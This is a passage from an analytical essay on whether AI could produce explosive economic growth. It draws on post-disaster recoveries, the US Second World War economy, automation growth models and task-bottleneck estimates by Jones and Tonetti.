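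On average, a disaster lasted about six years and reduced consumption by about 30%, and the country later recovered roughly half of that loss. The temporary part of the loss halved each year. By these estimates, consumption in a typical disaster falls 27% below its earlier trend and eventually settles 14% below it. This implies that consumption grows about 9 percentage points faster than normal in the first year of recovery, 4 points in the second and 2 points in the third. Nearly all the extra growth comes within four years.

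The averages hide large differences. The table gives losses relative to the level that consumption would have reached with normal growth.

| Disaster | Largest shortfall | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1940–1945 | 56% | 7% |
| Netherlands, 1940–1952 | 55% | 10% |
| Germany, 1940–1950 | 48% | 35% |
| Japan, 1940–1952 | 61% | 41% |
| South Korea, 1940–1960 | 58% | 48% |
| United States, 1930–1935 | 26% | 14% |
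| Chile, 1972–1987 | 58% | 56% |
| Average of all 53 | 29% | 14% |

Nakamura and colleagues estimate large permanent losses for Germany and Japan, despite the post-war booms, because they let each country's normal growth rate change in 1946 and again in 1973. For Japan the estimated rate rises from 0.5% a year before 1946 to 7.5% afterwards, and for Germany from 1.4% to 5.1%. The model therefore treats most of the boom as faster normal growth, and only the first few years as recovery. If Japan grew quickly in the 1950s because it was still rebuilding, its permanent loss would be much smaller than they estimate.

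Nakamura and colleagues also found that disasters are not generally followed by decades of faster growth. Many countries boomed for nearly thirty years after the Second World War, but no such boom followed the First World War or the Depression. Destruction alone therefore does not explain the post-war growth of Germany and Japan.

Smaller crises can leave lasting losses too. Cerra and Saxena (2008), as summarised by Nakamura and colleagues, studied 190 countries from 1960 to 2001 and found partial recoveries after civil wars but none after financial crises or political upheavals. *The shape of business cycles* (2023) examines more than fifty recessions in twelve rich countries to test Milton Friedman's "plucking" model, in which deeper recessions are followed by stronger expansions. Deep recessions did tend to precede strong expansions, but GDP often stayed permanently lower, and construction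 in particular recovered slowly and incompletely. An AI boom would depend heavily on construction, so a fast rebound in total output may overstate how quickly builders can expand.

### The American war economy

The United States entered the war with idle workers but no destroyed factories, and its output rose far above the old peak.

| Year | Growth | Output (1929 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 120 |
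| 1941 | 17.7% | 141 |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 168 |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 196 |
| 1944 | 7.9% | 212 |
| 1945 | −1.0% | 210 |
| 1946 | −11.6% | 186 |
| 1947 | −1.1% | 183 |

US output rose by 64% between 1940 and 1943, a rate that would double it in a little over four years. No large, rich economy has grown faster over three years. Output fell after the war and did not pass its 1944 level again until 1951. Even with that fall, growth averaged 6.3% a year from 1940 to 1947, about twice the normal rate.

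The American economy was only partly mobilised for war in 1941, the first of these three years. Field (2025) calculates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that barely 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war took place before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Car factories were still making cars, and machine tools were the only goods scarce enough for the government to ration. Much of the growth in 1941 therefore came from workers and factories that the Depression had left idle.

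American industry converted to war production in 1942 and 1943. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars and turned to trucks, tanks and aircraft engines. Shipyards mass-produced standardised cargo vessels, the Liberty ships. American factories made over 300,000 aircraft between 1940 and 1945, about 92% of them after Pearl Harbor. By 1944 munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing output. Mobilisation peaked in November 1943, less than two years after Pearl Harbor, and Field doubts that it could have gone faster.

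The government paid for many of the new plants. By Field's figures, government-owned factories and equipment equalled 8% of privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. If private capital had stayed constant, this increase alone would have raised the sector's total capital by 39% in three years, or about 12% a year.

The extra labour came from several sources. *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (Rockoff, 2025) puts unemployment at 10.9% in May 1940 and 1.5% in August 1945. Putting that many people back to work raises employment by about a tenth, far too little to explain a 64% rise in output. Women, teenagers and older people also took jobs, and many people worked longer hours. The armed forces grew from 330,000 people in 1939 to more than 12 million in 1945, and national accounts count military pay as output.

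Even so, shortages soon appeared. Japan's conquests in Asia cut off most natural rubber, and refineries in the north-east ran short of crude oil. The government rationed petrol and tyres, and households could no longer buy new cars or many other durable goods. Firms hoarded scarce materials, and production lines stopped and started as parts ran out. Workers were also scarce towards the end of the war. Rockoff nevertheless finds that total consumption fell from 1941 to 1942 but was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, although rationing and price controls make the comparison uncertain.

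### Field's case that productivity fell

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, argues that American manufacturing as a whole became less efficient during the war. He estimates that total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of labour and capital, fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, after rising by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. This contrasts with the usual account of the war, in which factories learned to make ships and aircraft with ever less labour.

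His main explanation is the sudden change in what factories made. Retooling a factory stops its output for a time. Rockoff recalls that when Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its production fell from about 1.55 million cars a year to 400,000. In 1942 much of American industry retooled at once. Shortages then kept many of the converted factories from running smoothly. Most of what their workers learned about making a particular bomber or ship was of no use once the orders stopped at the end of the war.

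Estimates for the war years depend on prices that no market set. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew further, carried more bombs and had a pressurised cabin. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected higher quality and the output of bombers rose steeply, but if it was worth only two, part of the price rise was inflation. During the war, government statisticians assumed that munitions prices were constant. If those prices had risen by a quarter by 1944, manufacturing output that year would have been about 8% lower than figures based on that assumption showed. Field therefore puts more weight on his comparison of 1941 with 1948, years in which factories mostly made civilian goods.

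Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, used archival records of individual aircraft production lines and found that larger government orders raised productivity, especially in plants already close to full capacity. Managers there improved production methods, passed work to other firms and reduced absenteeism. This does not necessarily contradict Field, because Ilzetzki measured productivity in physical units of particular aircraft, and Field accepts that costs fell while a factory kept making the same model. Both can be right if each model became cheaper to build but the losses from switching between models and waiting for materials outweighed that gain. Robert Gordon remains sceptical of Field's conclusion about the sector as a whole.

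The dispute affects the explanation for the growth in total output more than the estimate of its size. If Field is right, US output grew 17% to 19% a year because the country used far more labour and capital, even as manufacturing became less efficient.

### Comparing these episodes with an AI boom

An economy's rebound to its earlier level of output is poor evidence of how fast it could grow beyond that level. People in Hiroshima or Bosnia knew what to rebuild, where to put it and who would use it, and much of the equipment they needed was already being made elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so the rebounds in Rwanda, Libya and the pandemic-era world economy would not count.

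AI could produce a similar one-off gain by making better use of existing equipment. A factory that runs one eight-hour shift on weekdays uses its machines for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If robots staffed the other shifts, its output could rise severalfold without new production machinery, provided it could get the materials and sell the product. This would resemble restarting idle factories after a slump, and the growth would likewise end once the machines ran all the time.

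The war economy is a closer comparison, because it rose well above its old peak and had to change what it produced. It shows that a rich country can redirect a large part of its industry in about two years when one buyer guarantees payment and can override ordinary rules. Rockoff argues that a country could do something similar again, because hard work and heavy spending achieved this rather than a miracle. He has renewable energy in mind, but the argument applies equally to factories for robots and chips.

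The United States had a large reserve of labour in 1940 that it could use only once. By 1944 growth had fallen to 7.9%, even though the government was still spending heavily. AI could keep adding workers after the human reserve had run out. It would do less about shortages of rubber or machine tools, and robot factories would still face the costs Field describes of switching to new products. Measured growth would also be uncertain, because statisticians would have to decide how many old robots a new one was worth.

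The example of the destroyed capital stock gives a rough idea of what extra labour alone could do. If AI doubled the effective workforce while the stock of buildings and ordinary machines stayed the same, output would rise by 59%, and capital would be worth 1.9 years of output, as it was after the war in the example. If the doubling took two years, growth would average about 26% a year. Growth would then drop to 4.6%, assuming the original investment rate and normal growth of the workforce. To sustain anything like 26%, both the AI workforce and the machines it worked with would have to keep multiplying.

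## Growth models in which machines replace labour

In standard growth models, a shortage of workers stops heavy investment from sustaining fast growth. If AI and robots can do the work, this limit disappears. Depending on the model, growth then ranges from about 6% a year to fast enough for output to become infinite within six years.

### Why machines alone run into diminishing returns

In Solow's equation, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26% if the workforce and technology stay the same, but it doubles the number of machines that wear out each year. If an economy invests 24% of its output and loses 5% of its capital each year, it stops growing once its capital is worth 4.8 years of output, because all its investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines. A higher investment rate only raises the level of output at which growth stops.

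Lasting growth therefore has to come from more workers or from technology that makes each worker more productive. In their survey of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) estimate that such technology has improved by about 2% a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. Long-range forecasts usually assume that this pace will continue. Davidson looked at papers that extrapolate world output to 2100 and found that most assumed a constant rate of technological improvement. All of them took the size of the workforce from outside the model, often from United Nations projections. Because these forecasts assume slow growth, they are not evidence about how an economy would grow if AI did the work.

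### Growth when investment can add workers

If AI and robots can do everything that workers do, investment can increase labour as well as machinery. Doubling both doubles output, so returns no longer diminish. Output $Y$ is then proportional to total capital $K$, which now includes the AI workers, as in the simple model $Y = AK$. That model's growth rate, $sA - \delta$, can be rewritten in terms of the capital-output ratio, $K/Y$:

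$$g = \frac{s}{K/Y} - \delta$$

Growth equals the saving rate divided by the capital-output ratio, minus the depreciation rate. The capital-output ratio is the value of all capital divided by yearly output, and it is about 3 in the examples so far. The table shows yearly growth with 5% depreciation.

| Share of output invested | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
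| 24% | 3% | 7% | 19% | 43% |
| 35% | 7% | 13% | 30% | 65% |
| 50% | 12% | 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 100% | 28% | 45% | 95% | 195% |

With a ratio of 3, growth is about 28% a year even if people invest everything. This assumes that capital built in one year starts producing in the next. If capital started producing as soon as it was built, the 28% would compound continuously, giving growth of 33% a year.

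The top left figure is more surprising, because full automation with today's investment rate and capital-output ratio gives growth of 3%, the same as now. Automation makes that growth sustainable without new technology, and a higher investment rate would then raise growth permanently. But explosive growth at ordinary saving rates needs far more output from each unit of capital. At an investment rate of 24%, growth of 30% requires a capital-output ratio of about 0.7, which means that all the capital in the economy is worth only eight months of output.

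Erdil and Besiroglu calculate when this could happen. In the simpler of their two main models, technology is fixed and investment goes partly into ordinary capital and partly into AI workers. They set the exponent on labour at 0.7 and match the model to the US economy, with 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker, in dollars, is below

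$$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

At a saving rate of 20%, which is typical of a Western country, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate the actual cost from the computing power of the human brain, which they put at $10^{15}$ operations per second. At the hardware prices they used, a computer that powerful also costs about $15,000. Explosive growth is therefore just possible in their model if AI software becomes as efficient as the brain.

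The result is sensitive to that cost. In their equations growth is proportional to $s/\text{cost}^{0.7}$, so halving the cost would raise growth from 30% to about 49%, and quadrupling it would cut growth to 11%. The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not the robot body an AI system would need for physical work. They also assume that capital loses much less than 30% of its value a year. If AI hardware lost 15% a year and other capital 5%, growth would fall from 30% to about 18%. Growth fell only slightly when they added delays that spread the effect of each investment over a few years.

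A less visible assumption, that extra workers can substitute for missing equipment without limit, matters more. Growth of 30% with 20% saving implies a capital-output ratio of about 0.67. In the fastest-growing version of the model, 70% of investment goes to AI workers, which leaves buildings and ordinary machines worth only about 0.2 years of output. Each building and machine would have to produce roughly 15 times as much as today. More workers can move more goods through a warehouse or keep a factory running all night, but they can't make a power station produce 15 times as much electricity.

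Automation could also change how much people save. Trammell and Korinek note that it would raise the return on investment, which could lead people to save more or less. It would also shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income. Under the usual assumptions about people's willingness to postpone consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if technology keeps improving. Saving could fall that fast if people lost interest in further consumption quickly enough as they grew richer.

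Consumption can grow more slowly than the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines but consumer goods still need human workers. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production function for consumer goods, 30% yearly growth in the number of machines raises consumption by only about 10% a year.

Land and minerals also limit growth, because investment cannot multiply them. Natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If their share were 5% and stayed there after full automation, long-run growth would be 20 times the rate of technical progress, so technical progress of 1% a year could sustain growth of 20%. In an economy with a fixed workforce where capital earns a third of income, the multiple is only 1.5. But with a starting capital-output ratio of 3 and an investment rate of 24%, growth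 in the automated economy would take about 85 years to reach even 10%. For growth to accelerate within a decade or two, the capital-output ratio would have to drop suddenly or technical progress would have to be much faster.

### When machines also produce ideas

Faster technical progress is central to Davidson's case for explosive growth. In the past, larger populations produced more ideas, which raised output and supported still larger populations. AI could restore this loop, because an economy can turn higher output into more AI researchers. Davidson found that a wide range of growth models, including those that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century, produce explosive growth once capital can substitute closely for labour. Without such AI, he considers stagnation plausible, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers.

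Erdil and Besiroglu's second model puts the loop into two equations. Output depends on technology $A$ and capital $K$, and technology improves at a rate that depends on research spending $I$:

$$Y = AK^{\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\phi$ means that ideas become harder to find as technology advances. If $\lambda$ is below one, doubling research spending less than doubles the pace of discovery, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The ratio $\lambda/\phi$ combines the two effects. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated it at 0.32 for the US economy, so permanently doubling research would eventually raise productivity by about 25%.

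That is a weak return, and on its own it would not sustain growth. But research is not the only input that grows. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling capital doubles output, and doubling research multiplies it by another 1.25. Twice the inputs therefore give 2.5 times the output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Each round of investment yields proportionally more than the last, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. The condition is

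$$\frac{\lambda}{\phi} + \beta > 1$$

With Bloom's estimate, growth in this model accelerates for any $\beta$ above 0.68. Automated production therefore leads to accelerating growth even if ideas are hard to find and returns to capital diminish somewhat.

Erdil and Besiroglu defend this kind of model because it can explain both why growth accelerated for so long and why it then stopped accelerating. They accept that other explanations deserve some weight, such as theories in which laws and institutions drive growth. In those theories, a larger workforce might increase growth much less.

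### How output reaches infinity

Increasing returns lead to the same equation that Roodman fitted to history, in which the growth rate rises with the level of output. Written for the yearly increase in output, it is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+B}$$

If output starts at $Y_0$ and its initial growth rate is $g_0$, the solution is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{(1 - Bg_0t)^{1/B}}$$

The term in brackets reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, when $t = 1/(Bg_0)$. With Bloom's estimate and $\beta$ equal to 1, $B$ is about 0.32. Starting from a continuous growth rate of 0.10 per year, growth rises to 0.15 after ten years, 0.28 after twenty and 2.5 after thirty. At thirty years, output is about 23,000 times its starting level and doubles every three to four months, and it becomes infinite 15 months later. If growth started at 0.03 instead, close to today's rate, output would take 104 years to become infinite,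 so the initial jump in growth from automation matters as much as the later acceleration.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied self-improving AI, notes that equations of this type are the standard way to model feedback loops in physics, engineering and economics. They treat the feedback as immediate, so just before the date of infinite output, factories would have to build other factories within hours and then within seconds. If machines and ideas both take some minimum time to produce, output at any date depends on the finite output of an earlier period and can never become infinite. The growth rate could still rise without limit.

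In practice, the equation would stop holding before the date when it predicts infinite output. Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources to slow growth eventually if machines can't replace them, but only after the resources' share of income has risen well above today's level, so growth could accelerate for a long time first.

### Automated research without automated production

AI may be able to do research before it can do most physical work. Human workers would then still limit production, and the feedback would be weaker. In the version that Trammell and Korinek analyse, growth accelerates without limit only if

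$$\frac{\lambda/\phi}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent on capital in production. With $\alpha$ at one third, Bloom's estimate gives about 0.5, well short of the threshold. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as the profession has grown, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Their correction raises the ratio to about 0.6 and the left-hand side to 0.9, still slightly too low.

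Individual industries look very different. The ratio may be around 5 for computer chips and appears to be above 1 for AI software, so research in these fields could easily pass the threshold. But these estimates credit all progress to the industry's own researchers. If chipmakers also benefited from advances in optics or chemistry, the true return to their research is lower than estimated.

Even below the threshold, automation could bring a temporary surge in growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months.

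Adding researchers may not speed up discovery much if experiments have to be done in sequence. In some models, the pace of discovery approaches a fixed maximum as researchers are added, so growth has a ceiling however many AI systems take part. In others, faster innovation shortens the time for which an inventor can profit from an invention, so firms stop paying for more innovation. Existing data can't rule out a fixed maximum pace of discovery, because Bloom's method estimates only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\phi$, and the same ratio can arise when both are large or both are close to zero.

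The most developed model of research feedback, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), links several fields and combines two loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive; for example, better chips help software research. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

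In a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI, software research is fully automated, along with only 5% of work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The six-year figure depends on the returns to research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to measure these returns outside steady growth. If tens of millions of AI researchers worked on the same problems at once, their returns could diminish much faster than past data suggest.

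### GATE and the $25 trillion investment

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built a model called GATE to simulate the transition to an automated economy. In the model, investment pays for chips, better chip designs and better algorithms, which increase how much work AI can do. GATE calculates how much the world should invest.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reassessed the model after its release and were surprised by how early growth sped up. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of tasks. The remaining tasks hold output back, but less than Potlogea and Ho had expected.

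A further version of the model includes three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how much work AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their jobs can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE's timing is not credible, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. The default version gives 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely; the OECD forecasts 3.3%. The model also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, which they contrast with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The model's figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, which would justify a huge investment in automating their jobs sooner. Allowing for investors'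 uncertainty and the value that developers fail to capture cuts the investment only to about 15% of world output.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they can't fully explain it. Investors may have noticed obstacles GATE leaves out, including the cost of robots for physical tasks and the time businesses take to adopt new technology. But GATE also leaves out general productivity growth, which would speed up the growth it predicts. Its finding that partial automation can greatly speed up growth is more useful than any of its dates, because the finding still held when obstacles were added to the model.

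### Why RAND's figure is so much lower

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, finds much slower growth. It compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can completely replace workers and researchers. Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, growth from 2025 to 2045 averages 2.0% a year with assistive AI and 5.8% with autonomous agents. The difference averages 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6.

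Sytsma leaves out regulation and the difficulty of reorganising firms, so neither explains the low figure. He assumes that AI agents are perfect substitutes for human workers and that each does the work of one to ten people.

This is partly because Sytsma averages growth over twenty years. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 15 years and then by 18% a year for five would also average 5.8%. In simulations where AI agents make up at least 90% of researchers, growth by 2045 is far higher than with assistive AI. Sytsma gives the difference as more than 15 percentage points in one passage, 25 or more in another and over 30 in a third. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, but all three figures imply rapid growth at the end of the period.

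The number of agents also grows slowly in many simulations. Sytsma assumes that the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of output on computing hardware. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fastest case, it would spend 14%, because it saves 20% of output and puts 70% of that into AI workers. Sytsma also varies the computing power that an agent needs by a factor of 1,000. At the most favourable end, a year of an agent's work takes about as much computation as a human brain performs in a year's working hours, which is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's best guess. The computing power that an agent needs explains more of the difference between Sytsma's simulations than any other factor, followed by spending on computing.

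Finally, ordinary capital keeps an exponent of 0.35, so doubling the number of workers, human and artificial, raises output by only 57% until the stock of buildings and other machines grows to match. The economy invests 20% to 30% of its output, as many countries do now, which limits how quickly that stock can grow.

RAND's 5.8% is an average over two decades and over very uncertain assumptions, so it is a poor guide to the maximum. In some of the simulations, output in 2045 is several orders of magnitude higher with agents than without.

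### Limits that modellers calculate and limits they assume

A model's structure can greatly affect the growth it predicts. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Faster research contributes very little, raising labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030. Yet Korinek also co-wrote the study in which research feedback produces infinite output within six years.

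The two results are compatible because the scenario paper's assumptions rule out such an explosion. In its model, physical tasks continue to hold back research and robots do not improve rapidly. The model also omits some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound.

| Model | What limits growth | Where the limit comes from |
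|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fixed technology | Saving and the cost of an AI worker | Past saving rates, hardware prices and an estimate for the brain |
| Davidson and colleagues | Nothing, once feedback outweighs diminishing returns | The equations have no maximum |
| GATE | AI investment and tasks that AI can't yet do | The model calculates investment; its authors estimate how essential each task is |
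| Sytsma | Spending on computing and the computing power each agent needs | Ranges that Sytsma chose, some of them highly speculative |
| Korinek and colleagues | The share of work that AI does and the supply of capital | Scenarios and a supply schedule that the authors chose |

A limit that a researcher chooses may still be reasonable. Few societies would spend a third of their output on computers, and a cap of 10% may well be generous. Some chosen limits also have no effect on the results. Sytsma assumes that the price of computing can't fall by more than 99%, but at the 15% annual decline he uses, the price wouldn't reach that floor until 2053, eight years after the simulations end.

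The supply of capital has a larger effect. In Korinek and colleagues' model, investors provide more capital only if they earn a higher return, so a sudden boom makes capital expensive. In the simple saving formula, capital goods have the same price however quickly an economy orders them. If a rush to build raised that price by half, the same saving would buy a third less equipment. With 35% of output invested and a capital-output ratio of 1, growth would then be 18% a year instead of 30%.

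## Tasks that stay slow: models of bottlenecks and measured output

The models that predict the fastest growth assume that machines can do every job. Many economists expect some tasks to stay slow and expensive for decades, and to hold back growth however quickly the rest of the economy improves. How much they hold it back depends largely on the elasticity of substitution.

### How a scarce task limits output

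The elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$, measures how readily an economy replaces one task with another. When one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. If $\sigma$ is 2, the cheaper task takes a growing share of spending. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, its relative use rises by only about half as much as its relative price falls, so a growing share of spending goes to the task that has not become cheaper.

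When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and a slow one is a weak link that limits total output. The economist Michael Kremer built an early model of this kind in 1993. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), it was partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed.

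If $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$ and $a_i$ its weight, total output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i\, Y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With an elasticity of one half, this becomes $1/Y = \sum_i a_i/Y_i$. Suppose office work and physical work each account for half of all spending. If office work becomes ten times as plentiful and physical work stays the same, output rises by 82%. A hundred times as much office work raises output by 98%, and an unlimited amount only doubles output.

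More generally, if tasks that take a share $s$ of spending become free and the output of all other tasks stays the same, total output rises to $1/(1-s)$ times its old level. For other elasticities below one, the multiple is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of spending that becomes free | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
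| One third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. They put cognitive work at a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making it free would raise output by a little under a fifth, about as much as six years of ordinary growth.

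Growth on the way to such a limit can still be fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 90% of tasks free raises output tenfold. Output would grow about 12% a year if this took 20 years, and more than 30% a year if it took less than nine. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same automation over 20 years gives only 5% a year.

The formula also assumes that nobody moves into the tasks that remain. If everyone whose work became free could switch to the other 10% of tasks and do them equally well, those tasks would expand tenfold too. Output would rise a hundredfold, or 26% a year over 20 years. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the true gain would probably lie between the two figures.

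### Evidence that the elasticity is below one

Economists have rarely measured the elasticity of substitution between individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti start from estimates for labour and capital as a whole. A 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3, and two other studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for tasks, because firms hand some tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes labour and capital look easier to interchange than tasks are.

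They also note that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is what we would expect if the elasticity is below one. The comparison with AI is imperfect because computers needed someone to use them, and AI could replace the user as well.

Even a high measured elasticity might not last. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply to an optimistic estimate of the effects of automating remote work, points out that production has several stages with different elasticities. Remote workers might easily replace other inputs in designing a building but not in pouring its concrete. Once design is abundant, pouring concrete limits output, and the economy behaves as if its elasticity had fallen.

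The assumption about how tasks combine already changes estimates of current AI's effect on productivity. According to The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index implied a productivity gain of 1.8 percentage points a year if tasks are separate, and 0.7 points if the elasticity of substitution between them is one half.

### How much past growth came from automation

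Jones and Tonetti first ask how much automation contributed to past American growth. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and a firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. Because the costs are equal at that moment, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does:

$$\text{productivity growth} = b + s_K d$$

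Here $b$ combines people's improvement at their tasks with other sources of progress, $s_K$ is capital's share of income, and $d$ is how much faster machines improve than people. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income. Jones and Tonetti find that $b$ was at most −0.1% a year and $d$ at least 3.6 percentage points. They suggest that a modern graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate was in 1950.

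They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had improved just as fast. Productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%.

Both results require an estimate of the share of tasks machines did at each date, which official statistics do not provide. Jones and Tonetti got theirs from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that had existed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business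 in 1950 and 81% in 2023. About 1.7% of the remaining human tasks passed to machines each year.

This is a fragile basis. The published instructions to the model for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, apparently left over from the agriculture version. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. By March, the smallest gap in any industry had fallen from 5 points to about 3.

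### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop between research and output, in which better machines also take over more tasks, including research tasks. They then run the model at two speeds.

In the slower projection, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth of US income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the faster projection, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer simulation of the faster case, from slides by Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13%.

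The outcome depends on whether a ratio, $\Phi$, is above one:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{h + x/(1-\sigma)}{g}$$

Jones and Tonetti set $h$, the rate at which people improve at their tasks, at 0.5% a year. Machines take over a share $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, and total output initially grows at a rate $g$ of about 3%. With $x$ at 1.7%, the ratio is close to one (0.95 in the full model), and growth approaches a ceiling of 19% a year extremely slowly. With $x$ at 4%, as in the computer industry, the ratio is about 2 and growth eventually explodes.

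The slower projection is close to the dividing line. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaving the other numbers unchanged would lift the ratio to 1.3. Growth would still take decades to accelerate, but it would no longer have a ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti also model a case in which people always have to do 3% of tasks. Output still rises several-fold, but growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease. A nurse may care for no more patients than thirty years ago, but hospitals have to raise nurses' pay as pay rises in other jobs. Care therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods and takes a larger share of spending, so total growth depends more on its slow improvement.

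### Automation faster than any past rate

The 4% automation rate is the fastest in Jones and Tonetti's data, but it may not be the fastest possible. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have affected them much. The blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with robots able to do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. It also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the weak-link tasks. That is right about human labour, but the elasticity would still determine how much a shortage of energy or minerals held back output, and Bayesian Investor forecasts that energy will be among the remaining limits.

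Jones's reply is mainly about timing. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005. Jones (2025) adds in *AI and Economic Growth* that electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms had to redesign factories and reorganise work around them. He still thinks AI and robots may eventually do everything people can.

Physical work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, though this figure is a rough guess. In Bara's example, computing power grows by only 22% a year, and machines become able to do the physical work about 80 years after the cognitive work. If computing power instead doubled every ten months, as the total computing power of Nvidia's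 chips has recently done, the delay would be about 19 years.

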